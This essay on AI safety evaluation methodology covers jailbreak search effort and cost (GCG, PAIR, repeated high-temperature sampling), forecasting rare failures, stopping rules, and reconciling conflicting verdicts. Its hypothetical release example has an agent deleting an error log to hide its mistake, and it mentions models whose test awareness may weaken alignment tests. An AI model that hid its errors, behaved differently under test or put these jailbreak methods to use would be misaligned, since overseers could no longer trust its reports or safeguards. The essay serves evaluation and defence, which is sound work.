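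A search that found nothing can be weak evidence if someone selected which searches to publish. According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), Mayo's account requires checking the whole testing procedure, including the unreported parts, for this kind of selection. Suppose a developer runs a weak search 20 times, independently, and publishes one run that found nothing. Even a faulty model would almost certainly produce at least one such run, so the published result provides almost no evidence about the model. A likelihood ratio calculated for the whole procedure would show this, but calculating it requires knowing about the other 19 runs.

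In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) also distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are probable. Suppose the odds that a model has a fault are 1,000 to 1 before the strong search. If the search finds nothing, the claim that the model is clean has passed a severe test, but the odds are still 10 to 1 against it. Conversely, if one weak search finds nothing in a model that nearly everyone already trusts, the model may well be safe, but the search has added almost no evidence that it is.

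## How hard an evaluator should search

An evaluator who knows how strong the evidence from each result would be still has to decide how hard to search. Depending on the safety question, evaluators can search without a limit, match the resources of a particular attacker, choose the effort that best distinguishes between models, or publish the whole curve of success against effort.

### Searching without a limit

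Security researchers usually look for flaws for as long as their time and budget allow, and a flaw counts however long it took to find. This approach suits the question of whether any input can make a model fail. It is a good way to find things to repair but a poor pass/fail test, because nearly every model fails. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested.

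A government that treated any jailbreak as decisive would have to restrict all those systems. The US government came close to applying this rule when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes that decision to one alleged jailbreak that worked on a narrow range of hacking requests. A developer who tries to prevent every jailbreak will also block more harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models, but also get in the way of some legitimate users.

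### Matching an attacker

An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular attacker can break a model should search about as hard as that attacker would. Google DeepMind follows this rule with its standard of a "motivated bad actor", and OpenAI followed it when it assumed an attacker with a million dollars' worth of computing.

The rule explains why one model can be safer than another if it takes ten times as much effort to break, even though both can be broken. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and 600 will give up within an hour, 350 will try for between one and ten hours, and 50 will try for longer. If the model takes an hour to break, 400 people will succeed, compared with 50 if it takes ten hours. But if those 50 would cause most of the harm, the harm will fall by a much smaller proportion than the number of people who succeed.

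The example assumes that each person has to find a jailbreak alone. Once someone publishes one, other people can copy it in minutes, and the extra protection is gone until the developer fixes the flaw. Attackers can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends greatly on the model with the weakest safeguards. That is right if that model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. If it isn't, strong safeguards on more capable models still protect people.

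This rule is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows exactly what real attackers can do. An evaluator who assumes too weak an attacker will give false reassurance, and a developer has an incentive to assume a weak one.

### Separating models, or publishing the curve

Someone choosing between two models needs a test that one of them does better on. For models A and B in the first section, that test took about 4,650 attempts. Nanda and colleagues' advice to compare networks without a regulariser follows the same rule. Such a comparison can show which of two networks has more of an internal property, but it doesn't directly answer any of the four questions about safety.

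OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test clearly separates the models, but it doesn't measure how many attempts an attacker would need to break either one, which depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. If that chance were the same for every request, an attacker would need about five attempts for a 90% chance of breaking Sol and 26 for Astra.

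A test that separates models well can also mislead about ordinary use. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" around difficult cases because its models had come close to perfect scores on the older tests. On the sexual content part, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 5.2% of its answers and GPT-5.5 in 5.6%. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI forecast rates of 0.07% and 0.05%, respectively. The rates on the difficult test were more than 70 times as high, a gap much too large to be chance. The order of the two models also reversed, but that could be chance, because neither difference between them is large and OpenAI didn't adjust the forecast comparison for the number of categories it checked.

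A curve of attack success against spending lets readers look up the success rate for the kind of attacker they are worried about. Suppose attackers who spend $100 get harmful answers to 10% of their requests to model A and 1% of their requests to model B. For attackers who spend $10,000, the rates are 15% for A and 60% for B. No single score could show that B is safer against casual attackers but A is safer against well-funded ones.

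An evaluator who records when each success occurred gets most of the curve from one long search. But someone with only $100 might choose a different method from someone with $10,000, so the early part of a long search can underestimate what a small budget achieves. Trying several methods and taking the best at each budget reduces this problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card similarly plots capability scores against how much the model reasons before answering.

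Using a curve to decide whether to release a model requires choosing which budgets matter, and that choice requires a view about attackers. The best approach is probably to publish the curve and then judge the model at the budget of a named attacker, because readers who disagree about the attacker can see how the verdict would change.

### Attempts, hours, money and compute

To draw such a curve, an evaluator has to choose a unit of effort. Attempts are easy to count, but one attempt can take far more work than another. Beyer and colleagues report how much work two well-known attacks take at their usual settings. GCG uses access to the target model's weights to find text that will make it comply. For each request, it runs the target forward 256,000 times and backward 500 times, then samples a single answer. PAIR has another language model write and revise the prompt, and samples up to 60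 answers from the target. It needs at most about 60,000 forward runs, plus those of the judge.

PAIR therefore requests up to 60 times as many answers as GCG, while GCG uses more than four times as many forward runs as PAIR. Answers are the better unit if a company limits or monitors its customers' requests, and forward runs are better if the attacker has a private copy of the model and is limited mainly by computing. Forward runs are still an imprecise measure of computing, because the networks can differ in size.

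The amount of compute an evaluator uses also doesn't measure how well they set up the attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable settings, such as different ways of formatting the conversation. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's request. In a separate test on an older Llama model, mishandling a single invisible space character cut the success rate by 28%. A low success rate despite a lot of compute may therefore mean only that the evaluator set up the attack badly.

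Measuring search effort in expert hours accounts for skill, which compute leaves out, but experts differ, and they learn from each system they break. Measuring it in money can combine wages, computing and access fees into one figure, and lets a policymaker compare the cost of an attack with what a criminal might pay. But prices change, and an estimate can leave out the work that went into the attacker's tools.

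In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four models by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components, built software to recombine them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. The estimates assume that the attacker has the same software.

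| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The differences are so large that they would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong, but the dollar amounts are less certain. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, held some attacks back, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. An attacker who had to build the software first would pay more than $58, and an expert with a better method might break the strongest models for less than $14,000.

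### Expert time in AISI's tests

AISI's best-known figures on jailbreaking effort show how long its experts took to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The earlier model took 10 minutes, because an expert could use a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well once found. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

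The table adds what has been reported about OpenAI's later models.

| System | Kind of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its launch in July 2026 | Hacking | Hours in some cases |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, which also reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, according to OpenAI's system card, as cited by the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but AISI expected that further testing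 would find similar ones.

These figures don't form a steady trend. The slowest result and the later ones involve different kinds of misuse, and developers defend some kinds much better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Six hours for hacking may therefore be a considerable improvement on earlier models.

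AISI's attackers have improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the experts become twice as fast, a model that is twice as hard to break will take them as long as the older one did. To measure progress in safeguards, an evaluator would have to give old and new models to the same people with the same tools, and vary which model came first so that practice didn't always make the same one look easier to break.

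More capable models still need these tests. AISI used results from a public competition to compare models' scores on a science exam with how often attacks on them succeeded. The exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

### Matching the scale of use

When there is no attacker, the number of conversations people will have with the model takes the place of the attacker's budget. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 million conversations. An evaluator who runs 100,000 realistic tests has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, the fault would occur about ten times on average, and the chance that it never occurs is about one in 22,000.

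To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault beforehand, the evaluator would need about 300 million tests. This may be worth doing if ten occurrences would be catastrophic, but most evaluators can't run that many. A strong adversarial search is not a simple substitute. Jones and colleagues point out that a search that optimises for failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss a common failure by searching the wrong inputs.

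Jones and colleagues propose extrapolating from near misses. A pass/fail test records the same result for every question a model answers safely, but some of those questions may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and others one in a trillion. They measure this chance for each question, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

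Let *Q*(*n*) be the chance of failure that only one question in *n* exceeds. It is a rough estimate of the risk from the worst question among *n*. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, this risk grows in a regular way as *n* increases:

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* come from a straight line fitted to the ten riskiest questions in the test, after a change of scale. Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions each have at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The law predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in questions.

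| Number of questions | Estimated risk from the worst question |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

An evaluator with 1,000 questions can predict that one of the next 100,000 may be fairly dangerous, even if the model has never given a harmful answer.

### How accurate the forecasts are

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across more varied test sizes, 72% were. The typical error over all these forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points.

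Underestimates matter most for safety. The method gave one 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a single curve to all the questions instead of only the riskiest. The simpler method assumed a log-normal distribution. Biroli's log-normal, which worked well, described a different quantity and was used to forecast how long the hardest requests would keep failing, while Jones and colleagues were forecasting the easiest ones.

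Those tests looked for one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions and checked for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst question would produce the keyword in more than half its answers were correct 75% of the time. The method also worked for 100,000 system prompts that might make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what the model would do as an agent.

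Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. They think the forecasts could extend to billions of questions, but going from 100,000 tests to a billion conversations is a ten-thousandfold increase. They also assumed that later questions would resemble the test questions and that nobody would adapt to the model's replies.

A more basic limit is that the method needs near misses. If a fault appears only when someone types a particular phrase, the answers to other questions may show no trace of it, and the fitted line would not predict it. The evaluator also has to know which behaviour to look for.

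OpenAI's "deployment simulation" is a way to choose test questions. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and used an automatic judge to label the results. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its rules on harassment, or 86,000 in a billion. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the forecast with the actual rates, the two typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

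Replacing only the last answer in real conversations with one from the new model is much more accurate than extrapolation, but it works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. It can also miss problems that build up over a conversation in which the new model has written every reply. OpenAI left out conversations with images and those from users who had opted out of data sharing, and acknowledges that its labels are less precise for rare behaviours. An evaluator could try to combine the methods by measuring near misses on real conversations and extrapolating from those.

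### Margins for later attackers

A search budget that matches today's attackers may be too small a year after release, because methods can improve without any change to the model's weights. In AISI's hacking tests, two weeks of concentrated work on the software around a model raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as many tokens as it needed with unoptimised software.

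Suppose the cost of an attack halves every six months and people will use the model for two years. An attacker with $10,000 at the end of that period can do what would cost $160,000 at release. The evaluator should therefore search with $160,000 before release. In general, the margin is

*f*^*T*

where *f* is the factor by which attacks become cheaper each year and *T* is the number of years the model will be in use. Here *f* is 4 and *T* is 2. Nobody knows *f* in advance, and a breakthrough could make an attack almost free overnight, so the formula is better for comparing assumptions than for guaranteeing safety.

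A developer who can change a model's safeguards after release needs a smaller margin, because *T* becomes the time until the next test and repair. OpenAI says it will keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 throughout its deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier tests and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds matter more, since a model can learn to refuse a fixed list of old attacks.

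A developer loses this option when it publishes the weights because, as AISI notes, it can't repair copies that other people hold. The margin for an open model therefore has to cover the whole period in which anyone might use it. For most dangerous capabilities, removing the safeguards before testing is safer, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed ones are useful. Defenders have some time to prepare between learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. After a gap of that length, an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may be able to use an open model of similar skill.

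### What developers and standards require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model with High capability. Under that policy, the company used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100 or equivalent chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That search would take one chip about 80 years and cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour.

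This was a serious effort, but the total hours alone are weak evidence that the model is robust. AISI still found jailbreaks in every round before launch. It would be more informative to know how much computing each new jailbreak took to find, and whether that amount rose as OpenAI fixed earlier ones. If the last 100,000 hours turned up as many jailbreaks as the first 100,000, the search was far from finished.

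FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a list of attacks that a model should withstand, all of which other developers' defences already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard when they buy AI systems. Because the list is fixed, companies can't choose an attacker that suits them. Failing the standard is strong evidence of poor safeguards, but passing it is weaker evidence of good ones, as FAR.AI says itself. The list will need regular additions as developers train their models to pass.

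Government testers haven't settled on a common practice either. AISI reports that the international network it belongs to met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out best practice for evaluations.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An evaluator who sees the results before deciding when to stop searching can produce almost any verdict. A developer could stop after the first week without a failure, and a critic could continue until one appears. Even an honest evaluator can be misled by checking results repeatedly. Suppose someone compares two equally safe models using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, but checks the result at ten points and stops at the first significant difference. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

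A fixed budget prevents this but can waste effort. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, software that sets the conditions for stopping in advance instead of the number of trials. It stops testing a task or group of tasks when the estimated range for the model's score is narrow enough, or when more data no longer changes that range. Otherwise it continues to the full planned budget. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistical method, which combines information across tasks while letting their difficulty vary.

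In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, optstop skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the scores. The software records why it stopped each time, so another person can check the decision. Evaluators can first run it in "shadow mode", which reports what it would have skipped while the full test continues.

A hundred clean trials may be enough to stop an ordinary benchmark, but a model with a rare and disastrous failure would usually pass them all. This is why optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%: a single success at a dangerous task may be what the test is meant to find.

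A precise score can still be too low if a small token limit restricts the model, so the saving is most useful if evaluators use it for longer runs or better attackers. A stable result is also a poor reason to stop an adaptive attack, since GPT-5.5 stopped making progress on tasks where GPT-Red went on to succeed.

When an evaluator should stop searching depends on the purpose of the test. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that ranking models, choosing one and checking progress during development need different amounts of data. For a release decision, an evaluator can work out how much evidence is needed by weighing the harm of releasing a misaligned model against the harm of holding back an aligned one, and stop once the search has produced that much.

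### From cheap searches to costly ones

Evaluators can save more by trying cheap searches before expensive ones. An evaluator with FAR.AI's software could have ruled out two of its four models for less than $400 in total and kept expert time for the other two. If a publicly known jailbreak works on a model, ten minutes of testing is enough to show that its safeguards need work, and seven hours of expert time would add little until the developer fixes the problem.

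An evaluator should start with the tests that take the least effort, because a failure at any stage can end the process early. A model that withstands a list of known attacks should go on to automated adaptive attacks, then to attacks by experts, and, if attackers could obtain the weights, to fine-tuning. Before starting, the evaluator should set the final budget from the threat model, including any margin for later attackers. After each repair, the evaluator should repeat the low-effort tests in case the change has reopened an old weakness.

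For research, Beyer and colleagues similarly recommend that new collections of harmful requests include a small fixed set for trying out ideas, and that researchers use the full collection for their main claims. They warn that people may come to accept results from the small set as sufficient. The same could happen in a company with a launch date, where the quick tests finish first and the slow ones delay the release.

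Forecasts from a small trial can help an evaluator decide which search to spend a larger budget on. Jones and colleagues considered a red team that could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better model costing 10 to 100 times as much. Their forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100. In one case, the forecast was correctly in favour of the cheap model because the budget bought ten times as many of its prompts, even though the better model's results improved faster with each additional prompt.

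## Reconciling verdicts that conflict

Evaluators who stop at different points in that sequence will often publish different verdicts on the same model, and many of those verdicts don't contradict each other. A reader can check by working through five steps in order:

1. Check that both verdicts answer the same question about the same model.
2. Compare the budgets, the access and the judges.
3. If only the effort differs, place both results on one curve of success against cost.
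4. Find out what each search reports on positive and negative controls.
5. Combine the evidence or, if the results still can't both be true, treat the conflict as real.

The order matters because no amount of statistical care helps if two success rates measure different things.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues liken attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, that would not show the new treatment is better if the first figure was measured after two years and the second after three.

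On their account, an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and the evaluator should define that probability before measuring it. They define it with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria define which answers to a request count as harmful. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers make, and how often. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and access. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining the results of single attempts into one result per request, such as counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds.

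Two rates are comparable if they meet the conditions of conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which isn't true of a two-year survival rate and a three-year one. Measurement validity means the measured rates are good estimates of those probabilities. This condition fails if the judge departs from the success criteria or if the test requests differ from those attackers would make.

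Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee either condition. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures what it measured before. Different procedures can also give comparable results. For example, measuring toxic speech in English and French requires one definition but a separate test for each language.

### An attack with 392 chances

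Their main example comes from Huang and colleagues' study of Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. The researchers sampled eight answers with each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model selected the most harmful-looking answer, which the judge then scored. For GCG, they optimised a string of text for 500 steps, added it to the request and sampled one answer. The 89% therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer is.

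The comparison fails at the first step of the procedure, so a better judge or a larger sample would not fix it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that sampling an answer at 392 of GCG's 500 steps and counting any success would be a fairer test.

They also tested whether the settings themselves had much effect by taking 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had practically no chance of success gained a small one, while others became less likely to succeed, so the average barely changed. A request with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.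 Most of the attack's apparent power came from combining varied answers with many attempts.

### Plain requests as a baseline

Many studies of jailbreaks compare an attack that makes many attempts with a plain request made once. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline of one large comparison, which had tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the published success rate was 31% for the baseline and 88% for the best attack. When they sent each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of them succeeded at least once.

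The best attack seems to add 57 percentage points when compared with a single plain request, but it adds five when compared with 50 plain requests. Many of the other attacks scored below 60%. The five-point figure is rough because the researchers used a different judge from the original study. The requests also included the harmless ones mentioned earlier, such as the request for dating-app tips. Sampling at a high temperature can produce incoherent text that a judge wrongly scores as a success, and people using an ordinary chat website usually can't change the temperature.

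Results from Nguyen and colleagues make it unlikely that these problems explain the whole effect. Their strictest automatic judge counted half of the plain requests to Llama 2 7B as broken after 100 answers each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. None of the eight jailbreaks in the same paper scored above 30% on that model with the same requests and judge, though each had at most 25 answers per request.

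Anyone who claims that a sophisticated attack works better than repeating a plain request therefore needs a baseline with the same number of answers and the same settings. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting a single-attempt baseline, so that readers can separate the gain from extra attempts from the gain due to the attack. Some attacks would still beat the matched baseline. In OpenAI's experiments with automated attackers, an attacker that was given its earlier results beat independent attempts at an equal number of queries. The matched baseline is also likely to be much weaker on newer models that almost never comply with a plain request.

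### Rescoring the same answers

If two evaluators used different judges, the simplest remedy is to have both judges score the same saved answers. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, did this with 15,822 answers. The attack success rate was 53.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 50.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two judges ranked the tested models almost identically. So changing the judge doesn't always change the verdict, although it reversed the order of two Claude models in the case described earlier.

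Based on their reported agreement score, the two judges still disagreed about roughly one answer in nine. Most of those disagreements cancelled out in the totals, but they might not in a long search, where false successes accumulate.

Rescoring is possible only if someone kept the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. They also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

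### Conflicting verdicts on Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, evaluators disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability, as Anthropic said, or about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of the dispute to the first step of the procedure. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

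Other evaluators had tested the April version on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. Such benchmarks can't distinguish the models, just as a million jailbreak attempts can't distinguish two models that both eventually fail. When Epoch AI added newer and harder benchmarks, the April version came out about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% intervals (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months) overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

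Those benchmarks mostly measure the ability to exploit a known flaw. Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence for a leap in that skill is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws, so much of the rise could be due to more searching rather than greater skill.

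Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software, and produced four false positives. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found curl's other flaws. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if curl still contained flaws that neither Mythos Preview nor the earlier tools could detect. Testing with a planted flaw would help distinguish these explanations. Settling the larger question would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

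### When reviewers accept the conclusion but not the argument

Two evaluators can also reach the same verdict on a model but disagree about the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how likely Anthropic's alignment tests were to catch a fault. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

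In a later review, METR (2026) considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development to a dangerous degree. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's report didn't establish this, so an accurate summary of the review has to include both findings. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing reply as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation.

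A third dispute concerned a number close to a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning level for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this level if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

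METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the warning level. Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November. Estimates of 1.97 and 2 are practically the same, even though one leads to the verdict "not crossed" and the other to "crossed".

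The parties were also answering slightly different questions. METR estimated a doubling for well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress, both observed and expected. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

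Outsiders can't fully check this dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even researchers who saw that evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

### A release decision

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new coding agent. Four searches produce these results:

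| Search | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 1,000 harmful requests, one attempt each | No harmful answers |
| Expert red team | 60 hours with an ordinary customer's access | A universal jailbreak for hacking requests |
| Deception probe | 2,000 answers to routine questions | 120 answers flagged |
| Audit | 200 scenarios, 20 runs each | In one scenario, the agent deletes an error log to hide its mistake in 12 runs |

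The first two results are compatible. The benchmark shows that the model probably gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.3% of undisguised requests of that kind. The red team's result shows that skilled people, given 60 hours, can find a disguise that works. These tests are at opposite ends of the range of search effort, and the company could fill in the middle by running automated attacks for an hour and then for ten.

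The benchmark supports not worrying much about people who ask openly. The jailbreak counts as evidence even without a negative control, because someone can reproduce it and check that the answers are harmful. The jailbreak supports treating hacking help as available to experts and anyone they share the method with. The company could limit that help to customers it has vetted, or fix the weakness and have a new team test the model from scratch.

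The probe's 120 flags mean little without a control. Suppose the company runs the probe on answers to the same 2,000 questions from an older model that it has good reason to trust, and the probe flags 100. A gap of 20 or more would arise by chance about one time in six, so the flags are very weak evidence that the new model is less honest. They don't show that it is honest either, since the company doesn't know what share of lies the probe catches. If the probe instead flags only four of the older model's answers, the company should delay the release until people have read the new model's 120 flagged answers and found out what triggered the probe.

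The agent did delete the log in the audit, and 12 runs out of 20 is far too many to be chance if the true rate were 5%, even with 200 scenarios to choose from. This finding doesn't conflict with the benchmark, which gave the model no logs to delete. The useful control is to run the older agent, which customers already use, through the same scenario. If it deletes the log about as often, the new release doesn't make this problem worse, though both agents need fixing. If it almost never does, something in the new model's training has probably caused the behaviour. In either case, the company can stop the agent from deleting logs without knowing how often the situation will arise.

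Given these results, the company could reasonably release the agent with hacking help restricted and log deletion blocked, if the probe's control came out as in the first case. Averaging the four results into one safety score would hide the reasons for both restrictions.

The verdicts would still conflict if a second team, with the same skill, access, hours and judge, found no jailbreak, but the difference could easily be luck. If each team has a 50% chance of finding a jailbreak, two teams will get different results half the time, so the company would learn more from hiring a third team than from debating the first two results.

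### Tests with a shared weakness

It is tempting to finish by multiplying the likelihood ratios from all the tests. This is correct only if the tests are independent among models with the fault and also among models without it. For two tests that both raise an alarm, the full rule is

combined ratio = [P(A | fault) / P(A | no fault)] × [P(B | fault and A) / P(B | no fault and A)]

where A and B are the alarms. The second ratio asks how much B adds once A has happened.

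Suppose a probe and an automated audit each flag 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. An alarm from either tool multiplies the odds of deception by 9. If the tools err independently, two alarms multiply the odds by 81, and an evaluator who began with a 1% suspicion would end at 45%. But suppose both tools flag role-play as deception, so that the same 10% of honest models set off both, and both also catch the same 90% of deceptive models. The second alarm then adds no information, so the two together multiply the odds by only 9, and the evaluator should end at about 8%.

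Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger. If the two tools never raised a false alarm on the same model, two alarms would be much stronger evidence than 81 to 1. An evaluator can measure the dependence by running both tools on the same controls and counting how often they are wrong together. When there are too few controls for that, it is usually safer to count only the strongest of any tests that could fail for the same reason.

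Agreement between people can have the same problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, using only the company's internal report. Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but it isn't a second search of the model. Mu similarly points out that a jailbreak judge and the dataset used to check it may share assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak, so good agreement between them may partly reflect those assumptions.

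### Combining evidence in a safety case

Engineers in other industries combine evidence from different sources in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965. A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "this model is safe to release", into narrower ones that evidence can support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts that evidence into types, including empirical evidence, which comes from tests such as red-teaming, and mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour.

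This structure helps with conflicting verdicts because it ties each finding to a specific claim. In the release example, the jailbreak defeats the claim that customers can't get hacking help. It doesn't affect a claim that the model is too weak a hacker to do serious damage, which would have to be checked with a capability test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers record doubts of this kind as "defeaters", decide which to resolve first and state the risk that remains. The method also covers how to derive confidence in the main claim from confidence in the individual claims.

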